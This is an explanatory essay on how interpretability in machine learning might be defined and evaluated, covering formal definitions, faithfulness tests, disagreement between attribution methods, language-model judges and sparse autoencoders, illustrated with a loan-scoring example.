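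The notes on combinations are needed because a reader who knows how age and blood pressure each affect a risk score still doesn't know whether to add or multiply the two effects. They also explain why a linear model with 10,000 features is hard to understand even though each weight is simple. "All 10,000 contributions add up" is true, but Merry and colleagues call it "explanatorily vacuous" because it doesn't help anyone see which features matter. Sorting the features into meaningful groups, if such groups exist, might help.

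They are more lenient with decision trees. They describe how a tree combines its parts by noting that exactly one path matches any input, and they consider this simple and comprehensible. But the bank's published tree has 2,500 final answers, and this description explains no more about it than "everything adds up" explains about 10,000 weights. By the same reasoning, a tree of that size should also count as doubtful.

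Their argument against dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, is weaker. Even a small one with 336 connections has about 10^101 possible subsets of connections, and you can't tell from its layout which subsets do something meaningful. But having so many candidates doesn't make a good one impossible to find, since training finds useful values for the same 336 weights among even more possibilities. Merry and colleagues also present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it might still be explainable in another way.

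### A model of heart disease

Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. It combines twelve facts, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, into a total called η, with three extra terms for facts that affect each other. It then converts the total into a risk:

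risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

S is the chance that a reference patient of the same sex avoids the disease for five years. For women, S is 0.9832. The reference woman has never smoked and has average age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Her η is 0, so exp(η) is 1 and her risk is about 1.7%. If she smoked, exp(η) would be 1.86 and her risk would be about 3.1%.

The published explanation has twelve notes on individual facts, four on groups of related facts and one on the whole model. For example, the note on age gives the hypothesis that each extra year raises the risk by 7% to 8%. Its evidence is the model's weights for age, which correspond to increases of 7.8% for women and 7.0% for men.

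Merry and colleagues conclude that PREDICT passes, but two of their notes contain mistakes. One puts the extra risk for ex-smokers at 15% to 25%, while the evidence beneath it gives 8% to 9%. Another describes every weight in its group as statistically significant, although the effect of family history is not significant in women, according to the note on it. The test requires every note to be valid, so the published explanation fails, though correcting two sentences would fix it. The format puts each claim next to its evidence, which makes such mistakes easy to spot.

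The note on blood pressure drugs is a harder case. Patients who take these drugs have a higher risk in the model because, according to the note, doctors prescribe them to people already in danger. A doctor needs to know this, for the same reason that the hospital needed to know why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients. But no one could learn this from the model's weights, because it is a claim about medical practice. Merry and colleagues require evidence only about how the model behaves, and they accept that a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world.

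### Four symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions don't give engineers a way to test or build an interpretable model. They propose four requirements, which they call symmetries because each describes something that must stay the same when something else changes.

| Symmetry | Requirement | Loan example |
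|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can correctly predict the model's outputs | An applicant can tell which applications the bank will refuse |
| Information invariance | The model keeps the information its task needs and discards the rest | The model uses total debt and ignores the order of the purchases behind it |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's variables mean the same to the model and the user | "Late payment" covers the same payments for the bank and the applicant |
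| Structural invariance | The model has a form that the user can reason about | The score is a sum, and the applicant can add and subtract |

They draw the first requirement as a square with two routes from the top left corner to the bottom right:

```
coded application  ------ bank's model ------>  coded decision
        |                                             |
    translate                                     translate
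        |                                             |
        v                                             v
application in words  --- person's model --->  decision in words
```

Suppose the bank's computer receives the refused application as the numbers 20, 52, 3, 8 and 2, and outputs 0. The route across the top runs the bank's model and then translates the 0 as "refused". The other route first translates the numbers into $20,000 of debt, an income of $52,000 and so on. The applicant then predicts the decision from their own idea of how the bank works. The model meets the requirement for this applicant if both routes lead to the same decision for every possible application:

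translate(model(input)) = person(translate(input))

This turns Kim and colleagues' informal definition of interpretability, a user's ability to predict a method's results, into an equation. Barbiero and colleagues consider prediction necessary but not sufficient, because someone may predict every output without understanding how the model works inside.

### Too many inputs to check

Nobody can check this equation directly for most models, because a person would have to predict the output for every possible input. Each of the 100 pixels in a 10-by-10 black-and-white image can take two values, so there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible images. At a billion images per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. Checking a sample is feasible, but the person and the model might still disagree about an image outside it.

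Barbiero and colleagues use the other requirements to make the task manageable. If a model reduces each image to ten yes-or-no concepts and uses only those to produce its output, only 2^10, or 1,024, combinations remain. Knowing the model's form can reduce the work further. If both the bank's score and the applicant's idea of it are linear in the five features, six well-chosen applications are enough, because only one linear formula fits all six scores.

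The 1,024 checks show that the person and the model draw the same conclusions from the same concepts, but not that they see the same concepts in an image. A radiologist might call the edge of a lesion blurred when the model has recorded it as spiky. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proves that the check can be shorter than a full list of inputs only under certain conditions, including that the concepts keep everything the task needs and that the translation is sound. A translation is sound if the translated word applies to the same objects as the original, as "noir" does for "black". The theorem doesn't establish that any particular translation is sound. Somebody still has to check that, and for images they would have to rely on a sample.

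A bad translation can also be impossible to detect from a model's outputs alone. In an example from the 2025 paper, a model attaches its label for "one" to pictures of zeros and its label for "zero" to pictures of ones, yet still sorts even numbers from odd ones correctly.

### One form, different verdicts

Both definitions depend on the reader, so the same model can meet them for one person but not for another. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. A student can reason only by giving each condition a weight and comparing the total with a threshold. To match the model when one condition holds, the student must give each condition enough weight to exceed the threshold alone. The two weights together then exceed it as well, so when both conditions hold, the student predicts yes but the model answers no. A researcher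 who can also subtract something when both conditions hold predicts every case correctly, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

On this view, interpretability is a relation between a model, a reader and a purpose, and a definition can describe that relation without specifying the reader. "Poisonous" works in a similar way. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog, but vets and doctors don't need separate definitions of poison. Whether a model suits a given reader and purpose is a question of fact, though it may be hard to answer, and not a matter of opinion, as Leblanc suggests.

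Merry and colleagues include the purpose as a separate part of their definition. Barbiero and colleagues describe their approach as specific to the task, but the closest thing to a purpose in their equation is the output the user has to predict. Their definition would give the same result for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal and an engineer looking for faults if both could reason about the same kinds of model. The apartment experiments suggest that this is a real gap, because the people who were best at predicting the model's output were not the best at correcting its largest errors.

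One part of the relation, the accuracy of the explanation, doesn't depend on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation's fit to a neural network is well defined. This fit corresponds to the accuracy requirement in Merry and colleagues' definition.

### Can any model pass?

If a definition requires only that some suitable reader and purpose exist, almost any model satisfies it. Barbiero and colleagues conceded in 2025 that "in principle, any function is interpretable", given the right translation and a user able to reproduce it.

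The test by Merry and colleagues has a similar weakness. Suppose the bank treats its whole neural network as a single part and attaches the hypothesis that the output always lies between 0 and 1. For many networks this is easy to prove from the last step of the calculation. The hypothesis is then true, covers the whole network, and leaves no combinations of parts to explain. Merry and colleagues set no limit on the size of a part, so the only grounds for rejecting this explanation are its audience and purpose. Those grounds would not apply if the audience were a programmer who wants to know whether the output will fit on a percentage scale.

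Kitcher and Salmon made much the same objection to van Fraassen's theory of explanation, and it has much the same answer. Someone has to specify the reader and the purpose before the test begins, because "explainable" means very little without a reader. "Explainable to refused applicants who want to contest the decision" is a demanding standard, and the note about 0 and 1 clearly fails it.

Merry and colleagues themselves leave out the audience when they call PREDICT "inherently explainable". They wrote their notes for computing academics with experience of predictive models, but PREDICT's users are doctors and patients. They also propose that regulators approve models by reviewing such notes. The regulator would then need to choose the audience as well as check the evidence, because otherwise any supplier could name its own programmers as the audience.

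### Who measures the reader?

Barbiero and colleagues take the kinds of model that a user can reason about as "given", but a bank has no list of the kinds its applicants can reason about. The list also changes as people learn. If the student learns the researcher's method, the same model becomes interpretable to the student.

Their condition also requires only that a matching model exists among those the person could reason about, even if the person doesn't have that model in mind. An applicant who can add and subtract would meet it for the bank's linear model even if the bank kept all six numbers secret. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) proposes a definition, written by physicists, that deals with this problem directly. Under it, a full understanding of a model's structure also depends on whether people can query the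 model, whether its parameters and code are public, and how well its makers have documented it.

Merry and colleagues did not test the explanation on anyone. They argue that readers of their paper act as verifiers, so readers' acceptance of the PREDICT example would count as evidence for the method. This is weak evidence, since readers may accept a long document without checking every note, and the authors missed the two mistakes in their own review. They also say that their framework does not evaluate whether an explanation is useful, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires an explanation to achieve its purpose.

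An older definition, from Muggleton and colleagues, does measure how well readers understand a program. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as the average accuracy of people from S who study P briefly and then use it to classify new cases without looking at it again. If applicants study the bank's short rule list for a minute and then classify 85% of new applications correctly, its comprehensibility for applicants is 0.85. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) cites this definition to rebut a claim in Molnar's textbook that interpretability has no mathematical definition.

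| Definition | Reader | Purpose | How it establishes what the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merry and colleagues | A named audience | Named separately | The audience's acceptance |
| Barbiero and colleagues | The models a user can reason about | No separate place | Taken as given |
| Muggleton and colleagues | A population | Always classification from memory | A test with people |

Muggleton and colleagues get a number from their definition by fixing the purpose. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people used decision trees better when they could see them than when they worked from memory, so a score from a memory test may not apply to an applicant who is holding the letter.

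Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and presents this as a concept rather than a measurement scale. Experiments are then needed to find out whether a particular recipient understands an explanation. This approach is more modest than a formal test, but it avoids presenting an assumption about the reader as a finding.

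### Doing without the concept

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether anyone needs a definition. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical definition captures it. The newer proposals are open to this criticism. Merry and colleagues, for example, defend their test partly by showing that it matches common intuitions about which models are explainable, but that match is weak evidence if the intuitions don't reflect one clear concept.

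Krishnan adds that interpretability is often a means to a further end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that treating a lack of interpretability as the problem hides other solutions. A regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination could compare how often it refuses similar applicants from different groups, without knowing how the model works. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opaque models are a problem in medicine to the extent that they make it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to help doctors make good decisions with it. Some people who work on interpretability agree. The forum post *EIS II* calls it "a means to an end" and warns against automatically favouring it over other tools.

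The argument works well for aims that people can state and measure in advance, but less well when understanding is part of the aim. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires companies to explain automated decisions so that customers can challenge them, and a company can't meet that duty by proving that its model is accurate and fair. Caruana and colleagues rejected neural networks for pneumonia patients because they feared faults that nobody had thought to test for.

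Krishnan could reply that people can describe these purposes, too, without a general concept of interpretability. For example, once a regulator requires that applicants be able to contest a refusal, calling the model "explainable" adds little. Merry and colleagues come close to this position by building the purpose into their definition.

### Will there ever be a universal definition?

Murphy (2023) goes further than Krishnan, writing in the textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be" (quoted by Barbiero and colleagues). Been Kim, who helped write parts of the book, had expressed a narrower doubt in the talk *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds* (2021). After listing philosophical theories from Hempel to van Fraassen, Kim doubted that anyone would find a single best model of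 explanation "without context".

Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four symmetries refer to a particular person, so their definition is mathematically universal but still allows for differences between users. Whether this refutes Murphy depends on what counts as a universal definition. If it must sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable in the same way for everybody, the example of the student and the researcher shows that none can exist. Murphy's "never" is too strong if a definition only has to state one relation that applies to every model and reader, and the four symmetries are a candidate for such a definition.

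The four symmetries are only a candidate definition so far. Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that these four are enough, and they ask other researchers to show that existing criteria for interpretability follow from them. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed way to formalize some of those criteria, such as simplicity. The philosopher Raez expects researchers to give up on a single notion of interpretability but keep the number of notions small, and to let each depend somewhat on context and audience.

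## How can explanations be evaluated without a single definition?

Researchers can test an explanation without agreeing on what "interpretable" means, as long as they say what the explanation is for. A bank can test whether its refusal letters help applicants spot errors in their records, and the result will be the same whichever definition it prefers. But such tests are slow and expensive, so many researchers calculate a score instead. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation relied largely on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of testing.

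| Level | Who does what | Example for the bank | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do a real task | Auditors look for unlawful refusals, with and without explanations | Whether the explanation helps with that job |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | People recruited online predict which invented applicants the bank will refuse | Whether people can follow this kind of explanation |
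| Functionally grounded | A program calculates a proxy metric | A script counts the reasons in each letter | Whether one explanation has more of some property than another |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure what the explanation is meant to improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people, since an explanation that is better than none may still be worse than a colleague's note. If experts have little time, researchers can give them only part of the task.

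The alien experiments were human-grounded. Typical tasks at this level are choosing the better of two explanations, predicting a model's output, and working out what change would alter that output. Researchers can recruit many more people and control conditions such as time pressure, but the simplified task may leave out something important. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, the people who best predicted the model's outputs were not the best at correcting its largest errors.

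A proxy metric is only as good as the evidence that it matters to people. An algorithm that produces shorter rule lists is an improvement if someone has already shown that shorter lists help. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider proxies most suitable for kinds of model that researchers have already tested with people. They also accept proxies when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

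### What researchers do in practice

Most papers on explainability do not test explanations with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% mainly proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% gave a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, and 11% included a user study.

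A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the smallest percentages. If the model wrongly reported a user study in one of every twenty papers without one, nearly half of the user studies it counted would be mistakes. The questions also covered only what papers claimed, so 56% is the share that claimed to test faithfulness, not the share that tested it well. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

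Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, about 70% of them in academia. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Twelve had used a quantitative metric and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, which tests plausibility. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped at least moderately. People who found explanations useless may have been less likely to answer the survey.

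Another nine respondents had used only inherently interpretable models. Three of them also did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, although they could read the model itself. Nine people are too few for a comparison, but their uncertainty makes sense, because an explanation may be faithful to the model and still not help its reader.

### Why faithfulness tests conflict

Researchers have several tests for faithfulness that measure different things, even though faithfulness looks like the easiest property to score automatically, since nobody has to read the explanation.

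| Test | What the researcher does | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizing the model | Replaces the weights with random numbers and generates the explanation again | The explanation depends on what the model learned |
| Perturbing the input | Deletes or alters the highlighted features and runs the same model | This model's output depends on those features |
| Retraining | Deletes the highlighted features from the whole dataset and trains a new model | The features contain information that a new model can't get elsewhere |

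Deletion creates unnatural pictures, so the retraining test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", uses a new model trained on pictures with blacked-out patches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers remove the highest-ranked features, train a new model and measure its accuracy. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall much further than it does for a model trained after random deletions. Researchers have used the test only on a small scale because every comparison requires training a model from scratch.

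However, the retraining test evaluates a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose the bank's data record income twice, in dollars and in euros, and its model uses only the dollar column. An explanation that names the dollar column is true, and it passes the perturbation test because altering that column changes the applicant's score. But it fails the retraining test because a new model trained without that column can use the euro column and be just as accurate.

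Perturbation tests can also conflict with each other, because researchers must choose what replaces the deleted values. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and found that the order depended heavily on the replacement. They also proved that, for linear models, one group of methods is optimal when the test sets deleted pixels to zero and a different group is optimal when it adds random noise.

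In the loan model example, the table shows how much the refused applicant's score changes when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Feature | Set to zero | Set to the average | Raised by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +20 | +12 | −1 |
| Income | −26 | −6 | +0.5 |
| Late payments | +7.5 | +5 | −2.5 |
| Years in job | −8 | −3 | +1 |
| Years at address | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |

All three columns of figures correctly describe the same model, but income matters most in the first, debt in the second and late payments in the third. The effect of years at address also changes direction, because two years is more than none but less than average. The figures in the last column depend on the units of each input, such as thousands of dollars or single payments. This problem does not arise with pixels, because they share one scale.

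Picard and colleagues found that none of the common replacements removes information while keeping pictures natural. They propose generating a replacement image for each model, which improves the trade-off. Rankings are steadier when researchers run the test in reverse, starting from a blank picture and putting the most important pixels back. But 80% of the resulting score comes from pictures very unlike the training data, so the steadier rankings are little reason for confidence.

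Some researchers therefore report several tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines deleting pixels with putting them back, adds a randomization test, and, for the best methods, measures the smallest deletion that changes the model's answer. Several tests are more informative than one score, but readers still have to decide which result to believe when the results conflict.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the conflicts are to be expected, because the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open. Whoever designs a test must decide which inputs to compare, what response from the model would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They prove that three established measures can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Two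 of these measures apply to highlighted words:

sufficiency = output for the full text − output for the highlighted words alone

comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the highlighted words

A low score is better for sufficiency, and a high score is better for comprehensiveness. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "unforgettable", and either is enough for a model to predict with 90% confidence that the review is positive. An explanation that highlights only "superb" has a sufficiency of 0, which is excellent. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor, because the model's confidence is the same without the word. Both scores are correct because the word is enough for the prediction but not necessary.

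Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice that US lenders send to applicants they refuse. One US bank has proposed choosing the reasons by using a variant of Shapley values to rank possible notices by average contribution. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others unresolved. The commentary on Regulation B also leaves a choice open, because it lets a lender compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who barely passed. A test based on one comparison could give a low score to a notice that the law permits under the other.

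### When explanation methods disagree

The choice of test matters more because attribution methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

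| Data | Finding |
|---|---|
| Defendants scored by COMPAS (7 features) | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants |
| News articles | For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words matched in both identity and position |
| Images, ranked by region | LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 |
| Images, ranked by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 |

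Disagreement isn't inevitable, then, and it depends partly on whether the methods rank a few large regions or thousands of pixels.

Some of the disagreement between explanation methods also follows a pattern. In the COMPAS data, the plain gradient (how fast the output changes with each feature) consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Picard and colleagues proved that the first pair is best when the test adds noise and the second pair is best when it sets features to zero.

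In a linear model, the plain gradient is the feature's weight, while the gradient multiplied by the input is the weight times the feature's value. Late payments have the largest weight in the loan model, but income has the largest product. These rankings don't contradict each other, because the weight measures how much the output changes per unit of the feature and the product measures the feature's total contribution to the output. Software labels both of them "importance", so a data scientist may not realize the difference.

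In a further study by Krishna and colleagues, few participants had a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Among 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper combines the first two groups when it reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do. When participants compared conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition may reject an explanation that would have exposed a fault in the model.

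*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but the methods can agree and all be wrong. The training also changes the model itself to make the explanations agree.

### Adding several scores together

When different groups need different properties, an organization might score each explanation method on several properties and weight the scores for each group. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that blocks suspicious card payments at a European bank, scoring each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties.

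| Property | SHAP | LIME | Counterfactuals | Rule extraction | Similar past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Traceability | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Comprehensibility | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Actionability | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fidelity | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Debugging | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Rule extraction here means fitting a decision tree that imitates the fraud model. Mestre and colleagues combine the scores into three axes, called compliance, user comprehensibility and developer utility:

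compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability

user comprehensibility = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability

developer utility = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × debugging + 0.1 × efficiency

A different method leads on each axis:

- **Compliance:** rule extraction, with 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.0
- **User comprehensibility:** counterfactuals, with 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.0
- **Developer utility:** SHAP, with 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9

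The paper gives SHAP a score of 4.70, but its own sum comes to 4.9. Mestre and colleagues then raise every compliance score by 15% and every user score by 10%, up to a maximum of 5, because the bank's system blocks payments without asking a person first. After this adjustment, similar past cases and counterfactuals have the same user score. They recommend that the bank run SHAP on every payment, generate counterfactuals for disputed payments and extract rules once a week for auditors.

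This is a sensible division of labour, and setting out the scores lets others challenge them. But Mestre and colleagues assigned the scores themselves, from earlier literature and expert judgment, and did not test any explanation on fraud analysts or customers. They call the weights first approximations. The calculation can't confirm that counterfactuals are the easiest explanations for users to understand, because that was one of its assumptions.

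Small changes in the scores can also change the ranking. In their overall score, Mestre and colleagues weight compliance and users at 40% each and developers at 20%. Rule extraction comes first with 3.90, followed by SHAP with 3.86 (after correcting the sum) and counterfactuals with 3.80. If another expert gave rule extraction 2 for comprehensibility instead of 3, its overall score would fall to 3.64, putting it in third place.

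More seriously, the compliance formula gives fidelity no weight. A decision tree that imitates the fraud model could describe reasons the model never used and still score 5.0. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires companies to describe the procedure "actually applied", so a method with that score could still fail to meet the legal requirement.

### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

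Replacing assigned scores with ratings from real managers, developers and customers would take many participants. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) instead instructed the language model GPT-5.4 to act as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user "with no technical background". In each role, the model rated explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, from 1 to 7 on eight qualities such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability. This produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

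The assigned role greatly affected some ratings. The model rated explanations 1.84 points higher for simplicity when playing a developer than when playing an end user. The researchers describe this as a pronounced gap between stakeholders, but it may only show how the model plays an end user. They did not ask real managers or developers to rate the same explanations.

After averaging over the four roles, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with those of 48 people recruited online, based on 32 pairs of averages (four text explanations rated on eight qualities). This figure combines agreement about which qualities score higher with agreement about which explanations are better. If people and the model both give high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about the explanations. Someone choosing between explanations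 needs agreement within each quality. Those correlations ranged from a perfect 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, where people and the model ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders. With only four explanations, none of these figures is reliable.

The ratings also depend on the judge. The researchers gave the same prompts to two other language models.

| Quality | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 and Mistral Small 4 | Claude and Mistral |
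|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.797 | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| Faithfulness | 0.707 | 0.569 | 0.418 |
| Interpretability | 0.673 | 0.183 | −0.015 |

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the patterns broadly similar, which is fair for faithfulness, but two of the judges did not agree at all in their interpretability ratings. Mistral Small 4 is a smaller model, so its ratings may be worse, but only a comparison with human ratings could establish that.

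The judges' agreement about faithfulness is not reassuring either, because they could not run the model being explained. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, so a judge could have relied on what it had read about SHAP or logistic regression. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a perturbation test (−0.127). The ratings were higher for more stable explanations, but the researchers note that this may only be because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

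Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative check in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. They used a language model as a judge to score explanations of image classifications on nine qualities, and three researchers scored 192 of the same cases by hand. The judge's scores had a correlation above 0.60 with the researchers' average for six of the nine qualities. This supports using the judge for those six qualities on similar images, but it doesn't show that the explanations would help anyone with a task. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using their own judge to screen large numbers of explanations before a human study, and an imperfect judge might be good enough for that.

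### Testing the score before relying on it

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers treat every proxy metric, such as brevity or stability, as a hypothesis about a stated task. They call this task-grounded objective evaluation. The bank could apply it to its letters in four steps:

1. State the reader, the task and the measure of success. For example, refused applicants have to name a change that would get them the loan, and success is the share who name one that works.
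2. Choose a metric that might predict success, such as the number of reasons in the letter.
3. Write letters that differ on this metric and test them on applicants.
4. If the metric predicts who succeeds, use it to compare new letters for this task. If it doesn't, try another.

In the second step, the bank might also try the measure from Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, which is the share of possible changes to a feature that would reverse the decision. This measure seems likely to predict success at the task better than length does, but under the proposal the bank would have to test this. The experiment should record what applicants can do after reading the letter, not how satisfying they find it. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this especially important for explanations written by generative models, which can sound coherent while misdescribing the model they explain.

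Some claims about an explanation method can be verified without an experiment. For example, a programmer can prove that a method never advises applicants to lower their age. A computer can also check some of Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties, such as whether identical applicants get identical explanations. Finding out whether such a property improves the reader's performance requires an experiment with people.

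The main drawback is the number of experiments and participants required. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and a measure of people's performance in every cell. Ten tasks and ten methods would require 100 experiments, or 6,000 participants at 60 per experiment. The apartment-price experiments recruited 3,800 lay people, but 60 radiologists would be much harder to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest filling in only part of the table and predicting the rest, the way a film service predicts ratings for films a customer hasn't seen.

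Some researchers may object that this would slow the field down, and that useful methods can come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that anyone could see progress in deep learning as accuracy improved on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability has no clear signal of progress. Their survey supports this reply, since most respondents said explanations had helped them but many could not check whether the explanations were good.

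A harder objection is that the results may not transfer. A metric that works for loan applicants may fail for auditors, or for the same applicants after the bank changes its model. In the Airbnb study by Dinu and colleagues, SHAP did no better than simple weights on one set of features and much better on another. Designers may also push a metric beyond the tested range. If letters with three reasons work better than letters with six, that doesn't show that one reason is best.

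Doshi-Velez and Kim expect some results to transfer between tasks, because tasks that look different may have similar demands. Preventing a medical error at a bedside and removing an abusive post both require a quick decision about a single case, while a scientist studying a large dataset may have days to look for general patterns. They suggest that time pressure, the user's expertise and whether an explanation covers one case or the whole model may predict which explanations work, and that researchers can test this at low cost with simplified tasks. The alien experiments offer some support, since longer explanations and new concepts slowed people down in both domains and on all three tasks. A bank could start with metrics that have worked for similar readers under similar time pressure, and run a small new test whenever the readers, the purpose or the model changes.

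## Does the problem remain for large language models?

Researchers designed most of the definitions and tests above for models that output a score or a label. A large language model outputs text, so it can also write explanations of its own answers. People now use the word "explanation" for three things: an account of the model's internal mechanisms, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and its reply when someone asks why it gave an answer.

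Suppose the bank replaces its linear model with a language model that reads the whole application file and writes "approve" or "refuse". An engineer might find that refusals depend on a part of the network that responds to mentions of debt. The model might also write several paragraphs weighing debt against income before it decides. If a loan officer then asks why the application was refused, the model might reply that the applicant owes too much. These three accounts of the same refusal can contradict each other, and each has to meet different conditions.

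| | Internal mechanisms | Written reasoning | Reply to "why?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful if | Changing the parts it names changes the output as it predicts | The written steps influenced the decision | The reasons it gives are the ones that influenced the earlier decision |
| Complete if | It includes every part that matters, including backups | The model took no important step without writing it down | It leaves out no main reason |
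| Comprehensible to | Mostly specialists | Readers who know the subject and have time to read it | Almost anyone, though only an expert may notice a mistake |

### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) contrasts it with feature attribution, which measures how much each input matters but doesn't trace the causal steps from input to output. The field's founders compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

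A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and repeatedly predicts the next piece. For each prediction, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Researchers hoped each neuron would have one recognizable function, but some seemed to have several. One well-known neuron, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts spreads each concept across many neurons, so a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts.

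A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. One half turns the activations into a list of "features", most of which are zero for any given text. The other half rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training reduces this total:

loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features)

A researcher or another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and gives it a name such as "debt". The number λ sets the balance between two of the properties discussed earlier. Raising it makes the description more compact, because fewer features are active at once, but less complete, because the rebuilt activations are less accurate.

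The loss of completeness can be large. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated the effect of replacing one layer's activations with a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The language model then usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate is a rough extrapolation and is now two years old, but it shows why a list of readable features may not account for everything the model can do.

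A circuit is a group of features or neurons that work together on a task. To find one, researchers switch off parts of the network, or replace their activations with those from a different text, and see whether the output changes.

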